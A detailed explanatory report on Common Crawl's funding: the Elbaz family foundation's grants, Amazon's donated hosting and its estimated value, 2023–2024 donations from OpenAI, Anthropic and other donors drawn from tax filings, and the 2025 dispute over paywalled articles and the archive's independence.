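# How Common Crawl is funded: the Elbaz family, Amazon's free hosting and donations from AI companies

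## The Elbaz family's money, 2007 to 2022

Common Crawl is a small American nonprofit that copies pages from the public web and lets anyone download them for free, as raw pages or as plain text without the page code. Its crawler, CCBot, starts from a few known pages, follows their links and saves what it reaches. Common Crawl publishes the results, called a crawl, about once a month. According to its *About* page, a crawl usually holds more than two billion pages, and the whole archive, which goes back to 2008, exceeds 10 petabytes (10,000 terabytes).

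The archive covers only part of the web. Most of its pages are in English, and Facebook, the New York Times and a growing number of other sites block the crawler from most or all of their pages, as Mozilla (2024) noted in a study of the archive's role in generative AI. Common Crawl supplies text in bulk for computers to process, whereas the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine lets readers browse pages much as they looked years ago.

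Developers of large language models needed exactly that, since a model learns by predicting text and needs an enormous amount of it, but they came to the archive late. Dallas Card, a language technology researcher who has studied Common Crawl's tax filings, dates the first paper he knows of in his field to 2013. The paper describes a search of the archive for pages that existed in two languages, as raw material for translation software. Much of the text came from hotel booking sites. The first large language model on Card's list is Grover, which a university team built in 2019 to write fake news and to detect it. The same year, Google cleaned the text of a single Common Crawl snapshot to make a collection called C4, and trained its T5 models on it. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, and over 80% of its training tokens, the word fragments that a model reads, came from Common Crawl. For the Mozilla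 study, Stefan Baack examined 47 text-generating models from 2019 to October 2023 and found that developers had trained at least 64% of them on Common Crawl.

### Gil Elbaz and the case for a public crawl

Nearly all of Common Crawl's cash from 2007 to 2022 came from the family foundation of Gil Elbaz (Gilad in the tax filings). Elbaz co-founded Applied Semantics, which Google bought in 2003 for $102 million. Its technology went into AdSense, Google's system for placing advertisements on other people's websites. Elbaz left Google in 2007 and that year started Common Crawl and Factual, a data company that Foursquare later acquired.

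Card traces both Factual and Common Crawl to a worry about Google, Elbaz's former employer. Factual was meant to build an open dataset so that Google would not have a total monopoly on internet data at scale. Common Crawl's own explanation is that Elbaz wanted to help researchers who could not afford to crawl the web themselves. The two explanations are compatible, because the organisations that could afford it were the big search companies. Nonprofit Quarterly (2013) still described the project as a way for entrepreneurs and academics to work with five billion pages that otherwise only a firm like Google or Microsoft could assemble.

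### Why anyone can look up the donors

Common Crawl files its taxes as the Commoncrawl Foundation and has been a private operating foundation under American law, by a ruling of 23 September 2009. This means it spends its money on its own programme, while most private foundations hold an endowment and make grants to others.

To keep the status, a foundation must spend a minimum amount directly on its own work. The minimum is 85% of its adjusted net income or of a notional 5% return on its idle assets, whichever is smaller. This is very little for an organisation with no investments. In 2021 Common Crawl had $10 of bank interest, so it needed to spend $9, and it spent $141,499. The foundation must also pass one of three further tests, of its own choosing. One test measures support from the general public and from five or more other exempt organisations. Common Crawl left that one blank and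 relied on an endowment test, which set a threshold of $3,419 for 2021, so its legal form never required it to find a second donor.

A private foundation must file a Form 990-PF every year, and the public may inspect it. The foundation also files Schedule B, which names each contributor of $5,000 or more in money or property, according to the instructions printed in Commoncrawl Foundation's *Form 990-PF* for 2023. Unlike ordinary public charities, private foundations cannot withhold these names from the copies they release, so outsiders can trace Common Crawl's money donor by donor.

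### The accounts

The longest run of figures comes from Commoncrawl Foundation's *Return of Private Foundation or Section 4947(a)(1) Trust Treated as Private Foundation* for 2021. Attached to it is a statement of the money received and spent in every year since the founding. The statement has a tax purpose: with it the foundation accounts for money that it has set aside for a project lasting several years. (At the end of 2021 the foundation was still describing that project as "in the development stage".)

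| Year | Received | Spent |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2007 | $350,000 | $0 |
| 2008 | $400,000 | $202,949 |
| 2009 | $0 | $267,109 |
| 2010 | $275,000 | $215,960 |
| 2011 | $300,000 | $228,326 |
| 2012 | $242,539 | $291,951 |
| 2013 | $370,750 | $396,282 |
| 2014 | $391,351 | $402,718 |
| 2015 | $250,000 | $282,386 |
| 2016 | $250,000 | $236,235 |
| 2017 | $200,000 | $274,538 |
| 2018 | $170,000 | $225,292 |
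| 2019 | $160,000 | $153,806 |
| 2020 | $75,000 | $119,076 |
| 2021 | $330,000 | $141,499 |
| Total | $3,764,640 | $3,438,127 |

Common Crawl received its first two payments, totalling $750,000, in the last days of 2007 and 2008. They funded it through 2009, when it received nothing. The public had little to use in those years. Card found from old copies of the Common Crawl website that it was offering actual data by October 2011, with users paying Amazon's charges for access. By the end of 2011 the organisation had spent about $914,000.

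Common Crawl's income peaked in 2014 and did not rise again until 2021. In 2020 it was less than a fifth of the peak. Common Crawl spent more than it received in seven of the nine years from 2012 to 2020 and covered the difference from savings.

One number in the table conflicts with another in the same return. The statement lists 2018 spending as $225,292, but Part XIII, where the foundation demonstrates its operating status, lists $170,000. The smaller figure is exactly what Common Crawl received in 2018, which is probably not a coincidence. In the 2014 return, according to data on Siviq, a website that republishes nonprofits' tax filings, an adjustment for set-asides reduces spending from $402,718 to $391,351, exactly that year's income. The 2015 return follows the same pattern. The larger figure is the better guide to what Common Crawl spent in 2018, and it is much closer to the total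 2018 expenses of about $238,000 implied by the Siviq page for 2020.

The Elbaz Family Foundation gave Common Crawl $450,000 in 2022, according to Grantable's *Commoncrawl Foundation*, a profile that the grant-search company compiled from tax returns. Grantable puts Common Crawl's total revenue that year at $451,447 and its expenses at $170,140. About $9,400 of the expenses was a bookkeeping charge for start-up costs from 2008, so the comparable figure for the "Spent" column is $160,758.

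Common Crawl received about $4.2 million in the fifteen years through 2022. This agrees with Card's reading of the filings, in which Elbaz gave around $4 million through his foundation and Microsoft gave $155,000 in two gifts. Card treats the two as the only contributors up to 2022, which omits only donors whose gifts were too small to be listed on Schedule B.

### Microsoft's gifts and the small donors

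Card says only that Microsoft gave its money about midway through the period. The 2014 Schedule B, as Siviq reproduces it, lists one gift of $35,000 from Microsoft, beside $347,500 from the Elbaz Family Foundation. By subtraction, Microsoft's other gift was $120,000, but its year is uncertain. It was not 2015, when the Elbaz foundation, with $250,000, was the only donor Siviq lists, nor was it 2020 or 2021. A fair guess is 2013, because subtracting $120,000 from that year's income leaves $250,750, which could be $250,000 from the Elbaz foundation and $750 of other income. But the same subtraction also leaves a round sum in 2016 and 2017, so it can't establish the year.

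Either way, Microsoft was a minor donor. Its two gifts made up less than 4% of what Common Crawl received up to 2022, and even in 2014 it supplied only about 9% of the year's income.

The public gave even less. In 2014, everyone other than the Elbaz foundation and Microsoft gave a combined $8,851, a little over 2% of the total. That is hard to reconcile with an appeal in which Common Crawl, looking ahead to its plans for 2015, told readers that "100% of our funding comes from donors like you" and asked for anything from $10 to $10,000.

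### What the money bought

Some of the early money went on hardware, including nine small servers that cost $24,084 in 2009. After that the two large costs were programming and hosting. These are the amounts for four years:

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Software development and maintenance | $347,642 | $235,201 | $82,515 | $96,474 |
| Web hosting | $36,202 | $41,068 | $30,656 | $38,852 |

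Programming costs fell by about three quarters between 2014 and 2020, while the hosting bill hardly changed. That bill presumably paid for something other than storing the archive, which Amazon Web Services has hosted free since 2012. In 2014 the foundation reported no employee or contractor earning more than $50,000, so several people probably shared the programming money. By 2020 all of it went to one contractor, Sebastian Nagel, a software engineer in Konstanz, Germany.

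In 2020, the year OpenAI published GPT-3, Common Crawl received $75,000, all of it from the Elbaz Family Foundation, and spent $119,076. Nagel's pay of $82,515 and the hosting bill made up 95% of the spending. The remaining $5,905 went to an accountant, an insurance policy and an internet subscription. In 2021 Nagel earned $94,548, hosting cost $38,852, and everything else came to about $8,000.

The 2020 figure slightly understates the archive's cost, because the pages in GPT-3 came from crawls of earlier years. A fairer figure is everything Common Crawl had spent by the end of 2019, about $3.2 million, which is still very little. Card compares the family's $4 million with single training runs that cost tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars in computing alone. He adds that $4 million is a lot for one person to put into what must have seemed, early on, a passion project. Common Crawl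 was the foundation's largest recipient, slightly ahead of the X-Prize Foundation, which runs technology competitions.

These sums cover only the archive's cash costs, not the storage Amazon donated or the unpaid board's time, so they understate the resources needed to run the archive.

### One family's charity

The arrangement meant that almost none of Common Crawl's cash came from companies. Card names Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta among the companies that may have gained most from the archive. On his reading of the filings, only Microsoft had given any money by the end of 2022, and gifts from AI developers began the next year. So while the archive was becoming standard training data, no AI company could influence Common Crawl by threatening to stop a donation it depended on. Amazon is the exception, since Common Crawl relied on its free hosting throughout.

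Gilad Elbaz was Common Crawl's president and signed its tax returns. He was also a donor, and the Commoncrawl Foundation's 2021 return lists him as its only manager who had contributed more than 2% of its total donations. Grantable's *Elbaz Family Foundation*, based on a 2024 filing, lists him and Elyssa Elbaz as the family foundation's trustees.

The board's other two members were Nova Spivack, a technology entrepreneur, and Carl Malamud, a campaigner for free access to public records. The returns for 2014, 2015, 2020 and 2021 list the same three people and report that each worked two hours a week without pay. Spivack and Malamud could in principle outvote Elbaz, the president, but if the board had fallen out with him, it would have had almost no other income.

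According to Siviq data for 2021, Common Crawl and its donor had the same address, Suite 425 at 9663 Santa Monica Boulevard in Beverly Hills. The suite could have been just a postal address, since Common Crawl reported no rent and answered "No" when asked whether it had accepted goods, services or facilities from a "disqualified person", a tax term that covers major donors and managers.

The tax returns contain no sign that Elbaz ever used this position to decide what Common Crawl collected or who could use it, but they don't rule it out. They also show that few people could have stopped him. Mozilla recommended in 2024 that Common Crawl be more transparent and inclusive about its governance, but Mozilla's study, as Card complained, mentioned Elbaz's funding only in passing.

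The more obvious risk was that the family might stop giving. Common Crawl began 2021 with $149,998 in the bank, about fifteen months of spending at the 2020 rate, and spent nearly all of it during the year. According to the statement in the 2021 return, the family gave its $330,000 on 20 December. Without that payment, Common Crawl would have ended the year with $8,484. The Elbaz foundation then gave $450,000 in 2022, and by the end of that year Common Crawl held $633,865 in assets, almost four times its programme spending that year.

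## Free storage and bandwidth from Amazon, 2012 to today

Since 2012, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, has stored Common Crawl's archive free of charge and paid for the traffic when people download it. Storage and traffic are probably Common Crawl's largest cost, but they do not appear in its accounts because AWS covers them.

### From paid downloads to free hosting

In 2011, Common Crawl used an Amazon arrangement called requester pays, in which the owner of the data pays to store it and whoever downloads it pays Amazon for the requests and the transfer. Common Crawl's bill therefore didn't grow as more people used the data, but researchers needed an Amazon account and a budget to download any pages.

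In December 2008, Amazon launched Public Data Sets, a scheme to host public data such as the human genome and the US census (AWS, 2008). Amazon hosted the data for free, and users paid only for the computing and storage their own work required. Common Crawl joined in January 2012. It thanked Amazon for making five billion pages easier to reach and said the move "also saves us money", which it called crucial for a young nonprofit (Common Crawl, 2012). Amazon now calls the scheme the AWS Open Data Sponsorship Program, and Common Crawl uses that name even when describing 2012.

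The early saving is hard to work out because the announcement gives the archive's size in pages, not terabytes. But at the prices AWS set from February 2012, storing the first 100 terabytes cost about $125,000 a year, over 40% of Common Crawl's total spending in 2012. Its total spending still rose that year, so other costs must have risen by more than whatever it saved.

### The terms of the sponsorship

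To join the programme, the owner of a dataset fills in a form about its size, growth, licence and likely uses. The form's first example of a use is training machine learning models. According to the *Open Data Sponsorship Program* page, AWS looks for open licences, good documentation, evidence of demand and formats that suit its cloud services, and it usually decides within two weeks. A successful applicant opens a separate AWS account for the dataset and links it to Amazon's billing, so Amazon pays for storage and downloads.

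Under AWS's *Open Data Sponsorship Program Terms & Conditions* (2025), a sponsorship lasts two years and then ends automatically unless AWS offers an extension. Either side may end it earlier by giving notice, and AWS may change or close the programme at any time. Unless AWS ends the sponsorship for cause, a wind-down of at least 90 days follows, during which the data normally stays online and the owner can retrieve it. After that, the files remain in the owner's account, but AWS no longer pays for them.

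These standard terms are written to apply to anyone who receives the programme's benefits, but Common Crawl may have negotiated its own.

One condition is that the owner must promise it has all the rights it needs to give the data away under a permissive licence. A space agency can easily promise this about its satellite images, but the promise is awkward for Common Crawl because its archive consists of other people's web pages. If a court ruled that Common Crawl lacked those rights, AWS could have grounds to end the sponsorship, perhaps without the 90 days.

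### How people reach the archive

The archive is stored in a single Amazon region, Northern Virginia, in a storage bucket named commoncrawl. People with an AWS account can process the data there without downloading it, and Common Crawl advises them to rent computers in the same region. Everyone else can download the files free over the web, as Common Crawl's *Get Started* page explains. These downloads go through CloudFront, Amazon's file delivery network.

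Until 2022, anyone could also read the bucket directly without logging in. That February, in the Common Crawl mailing list thread *Why yes, there is a 503 problem*, kasper, Weston and Nagel (2022) discussed an overload that had left ordinary users getting almost nothing but error messages. Nagel, Common Crawl's engineer, replied that he was working on a solution with Amazon's open data team. Two weeks later, Common Crawl (2022) announced the end of anonymous access to the bucket and directed users outside Amazon's cloud to CloudFront.

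### The overload of 2023

A worse overload began in October 2023, after downloads had doubled every six months for several years. A few organisations were sending enormous numbers of requests, sometimes millions a second, to a system that could handle a few thousand. The system returned errors to everybody, including people who had made a single request. In *Oct/Nov 2023 Performance Issues*, Lindahl (2023), Common Crawl's chief technology officer, compared the effect to a denial-of-service attack. The logs did not always identify the organisations, so Lindahl could not always ask them to slow down. According to greg and Tamari (2023), in the thread *Peristent 503s despite waiting between requests*, the trouble started on 17 October. One user in the thread was advised to leave a download retrying for days.

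Amazon's engineers helped change the settings, and on 17 November Amazon raised the archive's resource quota, as Common Crawl (2025) recorded in its status log. A limit on request rates, which Common Crawl introduced four days later, seems to have made the most difference. Problems have been occasional since then. On 4 July 2025 somebody began sending 100,000 requests a second, which again slowed the service for others, even inside Amazon's cloud. Common Crawl could see that the requests came from the United States but not who sent them, because AWS gives it only limited information.

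Amazon's sponsorship makes bandwidth free but doesn't guarantee anyone a share of it. Free downloads may have made the overload more likely, because under the 2011 arrangement heavy users would have paid for what they downloaded and had a reason to download less.

### What the hosting is worth

At AWS's list prices, storing 10 pebibytes would cost roughly $221,000 a month. Common Crawl puts its archive at more than that; a pebibyte is about 13% larger than a petabyte. Jon Toor, marketing chief of the storage company Cloudian, gives the 2026 price of standard storage in the eastern United States as $0.023 per gigabyte a month for the first 50 terabytes, $0.022 for the next 450 and $0.021 beyond that. AWS bills in binary gigabytes, and 10 pebibytes contain 10,485,760 of them.

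AWS also has cheaper classes of storage for data that people rarely read. This is the yearly cost of 10 pebibytes at three of the prices that Enterprise Storage Forum lists:

| Storage class | Price per gigabyte a month | Cost per year |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | $0.021 to $0.023 | $2.65 million |
| Standard, infrequent access | $0.0125 | $1.57 million |
| Glacier (archive) | $0.004 | $0.50 million |

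Common Crawl received $1,467,543 in cash donations in 2024, less than either of the first two figures. Nineteen months of storage at the standard price would cost as much as Common Crawl received in total in its first fifteen years.

The true value is probably below $2.65 million. AWS recommends that sponsored datasets use a setup that automatically moves little-used files to cheaper storage, and Common Crawl may well use it for old crawls. A paying customer of this size could also expect a discount. Amazon's own cost is presumably lower still, since its prices include a profit.

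The estimate leaves out the cost of data transfer, which could add a great deal. AWS's *Amazon S3* price page lists no standard rate for transfers above 500 terabytes a month, and AWS asks customers who need more to contact it. In 2023 Lindahl put the combined downloads of all users at 100 to 500 gigabits a second. Even at the lower rate, they would pass 500 terabytes in about half a day. However, some of this traffic stays within AWS's Virginia region, where transfers are free.

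### What the tax returns leave out

Common Crawl's tax returns do not show Amazon's free hosting. In the return for 2023, Commoncrawl Foundation left the section on noncash gifts blank, and Amazon is not among the eight donors on Schedule B. Nor is it among the 13 donors that Siviq lists for 2024.

Schedule B is the best public record of Common Crawl's supporters, but it omits Amazon, whose contribution is probably worth the most. The schedule covers gifts of money and property, and hosting is a service. Common Crawl acknowledges Amazon's gift prominently on its website.

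Common Crawl still pays a hosting bill, which rose from $38,852 in 2021 to $43,752 in 2023 and $68,728 in 2024, according to its returns. The sponsored account may hold only the public dataset, so Common Crawl may have to pay for other computing, such as running the crawler and the website. The 2024 bill is less than 3% of the estimated price of storing the archive.

### What Amazon gets in return

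The programme brings customers to Amazon's paid services. *AWS Open Data Sponsorship Program* (Stoner, 2023), a set of slides for a 2023 workshop, contrasts the traditional approach, in which researchers move data to their computers, with the cloud approach, in which they move the computing to the data. The data is free either way, but researchers who use the cloud approach rent the computers from Amazon. AWS advertises paid products for working with the hosted datasets, including Bedrock and SageMaker, its services for AI and machine learning.

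The larger a dataset is, the more reason users have to process it where it is stored. Downloading Common Crawl's whole archive over a one-gigabit connection would take almost three years. Amazon also develops AI models and can train them on the archive on the same terms as everyone else.

Amazon's documents and Common Crawl's posts contain no sign that Amazon has influenced which pages Common Crawl collects. In its catalogue, AWS names Common Crawl as the dataset's manager and disclaims responsibility for maintaining sponsored data. The standard terms do give AWS some say over practical matters, since they require the owner to keep the data useful and timely in AWS's reasonable judgment.

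The owner also needs AWS's written approval before making any public statement about its participation. Common Crawl has often thanked Amazon in public, but its posts are weak evidence about the relationship because it could hardly publish a complaint under these terms.

### Other copies of the archive

Anyone may copy the archive, which limits Amazon's power over it. Common Crawl also says on its website that there are copies on "multiple academic cloud platforms across the world", but doesn't name the platforms there. The identifiable university copies may be very incomplete. The computing centre of Purdue University in Indiana holds the plain text of the January 2026 crawl (Purdue RCAC, 2026), which takes up 6.5 terabytes, less than a thousandth of the archive's size.

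Common Crawl gained a more substantial second host in May 2026, when it put its April crawl, including the raw pages as well as the text, on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. In *April 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available in a Hugging Face Storage Bucket* (2026), Common Crawl described this as an early experiment and said that Amazon remained the main point of distribution. The Hugging Face collection has since grown, but it goes back only to the start of 2026. Daft, a data-processing tool, now recommends it to users outside Amazon's cloud. Common Crawl has not named any complete copy of the 2008 to 2025 crawls outside Amazon.

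If Amazon gave notice, Common Crawl would probably have time to move the files. Copying 10 pebibytes in 90 days takes a steady 12 gigabits a second, far less than users already download. Paying to store them would be much harder. Standard storage at list price would cost about twice what Common Crawl spent on everything in 2024, and the $1.47 million in assets it held at the end of that year would last less than seven months. It could cut the bill by moving old crawls to archive storage, but access would be slower. Another cloud company might also take over the hosting in the hope of winning customers the same way Amazon does.

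## Donations from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, from 2023

In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic, the developers of ChatGPT and Claude, gave Common Crawl $250,000 each. The table below lists every donor named on Schedule B for 2023 and 2024. The 2023 figures come from Commoncrawl Foundation's return, and the 2024 figures from Siviq.

| Donor | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Elbaz Family Foundation | $500,000 | $500,000 |
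| OpenAI | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Anthropic | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Schmidt Foundation | – | $250,000 |
| Andreessen Horowitz | $100,000 | – |
| Stanford University donor-advised fund | $100,000 | – |
| DuckDuckGo | $50,000 | – |
| "Computer Communications" | – | $35,000 |
| Allen Institute for AI | $25,000 | – |
| Hugging Face | – | $25,000 |
| Anaconda | – | $25,000 |
| Constellation Network | – | $25,000 |
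| Skye Global AI | – | $25,000 |
| Peter Zhang | – | $25,000 |
| Microsoft | – | $20,000 |
| AT Kearney | – | $15,000 |
| Civic Ventures | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Not itemised | $10,251 | $10,043 |
| Total contributions | $1,297,751 | $1,467,543 |

Common Crawl received almost $2.8 million in these two years, about two thirds of what it had received in the previous fifteen.

OpenAI and Anthropic each gave Common Crawl $250,000 in 2023 and the same again in 2024. Together they gave $1 million over the two years, as much as the Elbaz foundation. Some press accounts, such as PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, mention only the 2023 gifts. That article draws on an investigation that The Atlantic published on 4 November 2025, three days before Common Crawl's finance chief signed the 2024 return.

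The companies' donations added to the Elbaz family's funding rather than replacing it. After the companies began donating, the family gave $500,000 a year, more than in any earlier year.

The other donors gave less consistently. Andreessen Horowitz, Stanford, DuckDuckGo and the Allen Institute gave a total of $275,000 in 2023, but none of them is on the 2024 list. The Schmidt Foundation's gift nearly replaced that amount.

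### Who the other donors are

The donors included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm; DuckDuckGo, which runs a search engine; the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle; Anaconda, which distributes software for the Python programming language; and AT Kearney, a consulting firm. Microsoft donated again, but gave less than it had either time before.

"Computer Communications" is almost certainly the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association for technology companies. The return lists the donor's address as 25 Massachusetts Avenue in Washington, the same address CCIA gives for its American office. CCIA's logo also appears on Common Crawl's *Collaborators* page.

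The Schmidt Foundation is harder to identify. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, has charities with similar names, but the return gives only a street address in San Francisco. A matching grant in a foundation's own return would confirm which one donated, but Grantable, which collects records of such grants, lists none.

The person behind the Stanford gift is unknown too. In a donor-advised fund, someone gives money to a charity, here Stanford, and then recommends where the charity should send it. The charity is the legal donor, so its name goes on Schedule B. Grantable dates a $100,000 Stanford grant to 2024. This is probably the same gift, since Stanford's accounting year doesn't follow the calendar and Common Crawl's 2024 schedule has no Stanford entry.

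Constellation Network was a partner as well as a donor. Common Crawl has published a post about their joint work on using a blockchain to show where its data came from and that it is authentic. The return doesn't indicate whether the $25,000 was for that project.

The Maria Foundation probably accounts for nearly all of the "not itemised" row. According to Grantable, it reported giving Common Crawl $10,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. Gifts of that size belong on Schedule B, which seems to omit them. If the row includes them, small donors gave a total of $251 in 2023 and $43 in 2024.

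### Shares of income and spending

OpenAI and Anthropic together gave Common Crawl $500,000 a year in 2023 and 2024. This was 38.5% of contributions in 2023 and 34% in 2024, and it equaled 83% of expenses in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The two percentages for 2023 differ widely because Common Crawl spent less than half of what it received that year and saved $697,664. They are close for 2024 because it spent about 90% of its income.

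The two companies' donations equaled 83% of Common Crawl's expenses in 2023, but the Elbaz foundation gave the same amount, so the 83% does not mean that the companies paid for most of that year's work.

A better test of dependence is to subtract the companies' donations and keep spending the same. Common Crawl would still have had a surplus of almost $198,000 in 2023. In 2024 it would have had a deficit of about $359,000 and ended the year with $472,532, enough for a little over four months of spending, instead of $1.47 million. It could therefore have paid for everything it did in those two years without OpenAI and Anthropic, though it might not have hired so many people with so little in reserve.

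The reserve matters because the gifts seem to arrive late in the year. Common Crawl's average cash balance in 2023 was $644,401, barely more than it had in January and less than half what it had at the end of December. In 2024 the average, $971,750, was below both the opening and the closing balance, so Common Crawl must have spent some of its savings during the year before new gifts replaced them.

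Losing either company's donation would not have caused a crisis. If one of them had given nothing in 2024, Common Crawl would have been about $109,000 short. Without both companies' donations, or without the Elbaz foundation's, it would have been $359,000 short, and its savings at the end of 2024 could cover a gap of that size for about four years. Common Crawl was in a much safer position than in 2021, when it depended on a single payment in December.

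### What the money paid for

Common Crawl's expenses rose from $170,140 in 2022 to $600,149 in 2023 and $1,326,638 in 2024, nearly eight times as much in two years. Most of the money went on people:

| | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Officers' pay | $0 | $386,569 |
| Other staff costs | $45,510 | $232,277 |
| Consultants | $463,669 | $488,261 |
| Travel, conferences and events | $28,910 | $113,243 |
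| Web hosting | $43,752 | $68,728 |
| Everything else | $18,308 | $37,560 |
| Total | $600,149 | $1,326,638 |

Rich Skrenta, who created the search engine blekko, became executive director in 2023. Common Crawl dates the expansion of its staff, public engagement and research partnerships to that year. Greg Lindahl, blekko's former technology chief, had advised Common Crawl since 2012 and joined full-time in 2023, according to Common Crawl's *Greg Lindahl* profile.

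In 2024 Skrenta earned $179,211 and Lindahl $173,283. Their combined pay was more than twice Common Crawl's total spending in 2022. Michael Birnbach, the part-time finance chief, earned $34,075 for ten hours a week, and Jennifer English, a programme manager, earned $89,490.

The 2023 return is less clear about who received the money. It lists no paid officers and no employee earning more than $50,000, and it does not name Skrenta as an officer. He and Lindahl may have worked as consultants at first, but the only contractor listed is Nagel, the engineer, who received $130,517. Another $333,152 went to unnamed consultants. Filers must list their five highest-paid contractors above $50,000, so either at least seven people shared the $333,152 or the list is incomplete.

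The second explanation seems more likely given the 2024 return, which lists only one contractor, Thom Vaughan, with $84,689. Nagel is missing, although he was still on the team in November 2025. The totals in these returns are probably accurate, but the lists of individuals don't reliably show who worked for Common Crawl.

Common Crawl's 2021 return showed one contractor and an unpaid board. In November 2025, its *Our Team* page listed twelve staff and volunteers, including a research scientist, a head of marketing, a partner manager and a lawyer. Common Crawl now says it has about 18 staff.

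Common Crawl was already publishing crawls in 2020, on less than a tenth of its 2024 budget, so the extra money has gone more to expanding the organisation than to the archive itself. If the companies stopped donating, Common Crawl could probably keep collecting pages with a much smaller team, but it would have fewer people to do research, answer publishers and keep the download system working.

### Purposes and conditions

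The fullest public statement about the terms of the gifts is *Setting the Record Straight* (Skrenta, 2025), Common Crawl's reply to The Atlantic. Skrenta wrote that AI companies and others had donated towards the cost of running and maintaining the archive, and that no donor "has any control over what we collect, publish, or remove". Common Crawl has not published any gift agreements, and OpenAI and Anthropic have not publicly explained what their gifts were for or whether they came with conditions.

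The tax returns don't show whether a gift came with conditions. Only social clubs and fraternal societies fill in the Schedule B columns for the purpose and use of each gift. The balance sheet line for money that donors have restricted to a particular use is for foundations that follow an accounting standard that Common Crawl doesn't follow.

Some donors stated a purpose in their own filings, which Grantable has collected. The Elbaz foundation gave its money "to build and maintain an open repository of web crawl data" that anyone can use. Stanford and the Maria Foundation wrote "general support", and the Allen Institute wrote "research". Grantable has no entry for OpenAI or Anthropic.

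Skrenta also described the donations as "a small fraction of our overall operating needs". That is hard to reconcile with the returns, which show that two AI companies alone gave the equivalent of 83% of expenses in 2023 and 38% in 2024. The statement is easier to defend if "operating needs" includes Amazon's free hosting. Adding storage at Amazon's full list price, roughly $2.65 million a year, to the 2024 expenses would reduce the two companies' share to about an eighth. Skrenta may well have been counting this way, since PPC Land reports him as saying that Common Crawl costs "millions of dollars" to run, and its cash expenses in 2024 were only $1.3 million.

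Common Crawl appears to have wrongly answered "No" on its 2023 and 2024 tax returns to the question of whether anyone had become a "substantial contributor" during the year. Under tax law, a substantial contributor is anyone who has given a foundation more than $5,000 and more than 2% of everything it has ever received. By the end of 2023 the threshold for Common Crawl was about $110,000, and OpenAI and Anthropic had each given more than twice that. The Schmidt Foundation passed the threshold in 2024.

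This matters because the form also asks about dealings with "disqualified persons", who include substantial contributors. Common Crawl reported that it had not sold them anything, lent them money or provided them with goods or services in either year. That would be useful evidence that its AI donors got nothing special in return, but Common Crawl may not have had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind when it answered.

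### 2025 and 2026

No public list of donors exists for 2025 or 2026. Common Crawl's return for 2025 was due by mid-November 2026, with the usual extension, but no public copy has appeared yet. Common Crawl signed its last two returns each in November of the year after the one it covered, so the public may not learn of a gift made in January until almost two years later.

Skrenta wrote that Common Crawl discloses donations in its financial statements, which in practice seems to mean the tax returns. In autumn 2026 the menu on its home page had no link to a donor list or financial reports. The *About* page still describes the Elbaz foundation as the primary funder and does not mention the AI companies. The family is the largest single donor, but it supplied only about a third of contributions in 2024.

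Common Crawl's *Collaborators* page is the closest thing to a list of sponsors, but it shows logos without amounts or dates. In April 2026 it included Andreessen Horowitz, the Allen Institute, Constellation, Hugging Face and Kearney, but not OpenAI or Anthropic, the two largest corporate donors. Research centres and standards groups also appear there, so a logo doesn't prove a donation. The chipmaker NVIDIA and the investment firm Tola Capital are on the page but not on either year's Schedule B. They may have given money since 2024 or helped in some other way. The page already showed both logos in August 2025, when the full set was nearly the same.

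Common Crawl spent about $1.1 million on staff and consultants in 2024. A team of 18 probably costs more than that, so it has presumably raised more money since then or begun to spend its savings.

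## The dispute over Common Crawl's independence, 2025 and 2026

On 4 November 2025 The Atlantic accused Common Crawl of supplying AI developers with millions of paywalled news articles and of misleading publishers who had asked it to remove their work. In the article, *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, Alex Reisner (2025) also wrote that Common Crawl had become "cozier" with the AI industry, and pointed to the $250,000 that OpenAI and Anthropic had each given it in 2023.

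Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, published a reply the same day. He denied that Common Crawl lied to publishers or did the AI industry's "dirty work", and said that no donor controlled it.

The donations became controversial because of the accusations about how Common Crawl handles publishers' articles. AI developers benefit when the archive keeps articles that publishers want removed, so donations from those developers may give Common Crawl a reason to keep them.

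### Paywalls and removal requests

Some news sites send the full text of an article to every visitor's browser, which then runs code to check for a subscription. Common Crawl's crawler never runs that code, so it can save the whole article, as PPC Land explained in *News publishers target Common Crawl* (2026). Skrenta replied that the crawler does not go "behind paywalls" or log in to websites. Both can be true, because these sites send the text before the paywall appears.

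The New York Times asked Common Crawl to remove its articles in July 2023, and the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, began making similar requests a year later. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish group that about half of the content was gone. Reisner found that articles from the Times and the Danish publishers were still available and that the archive's content files showed no changes since 2016.

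Skrenta said nobody can edit the files after publication without breaking their integrity. Common Crawl instead leaves the pages out of later crawls and hides them from its search tools. This supports Reisner's main point, since anyone who downloads the old files still gets the articles. It is still unclear what the lawyer had counted as removed.

### Common Crawl's claims about its donors

Skrenta called the AI companies' donations "a small fraction" of Common Crawl's needs, which is defensible only if those needs include Amazon's free hosting. But counting the hosting makes Common Crawl look more dependent on AI companies overall, because Amazon develops AI models too. Support from Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic came to about 79% of Common Crawl's total costs in 2024 with storage valued at list price, or about 55% at Amazon's much lower price for archive storage.

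Skrenta's second claim, that Common Crawl discloses the donations publicly, was only partly true when he made it. Commoncrawl Foundation had signed its 2023 return, which names both companies, on 13 November 2024. It signed the 2024 return, which lists another $500,000 from them, three days after his reply, within the usual extended deadline. The foundation was also legally required to disclose the donations. In his reply, Skrenta mentioned "some AI companies" but didn't say which ones or how much they gave.

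The claim that no donor has any control over the archive is harder to check. No public document shows a donor telling Common Crawl what to collect, publish or remove, and the tax returns list nobody as representing OpenAI or Anthropic on its board. A written policy on conflicts of interest would be some further evidence, but Common Crawl does not appear to have published one. In September 2026 the menu on its home page linked to a privacy policy and terms of use, but not to any policy on conflicts or gifts. The tax returns don't show whether it has a conflicts policy, because Form 990-PF, unlike the form for ordinary public charities, has no question about one.

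### Influence without instructions

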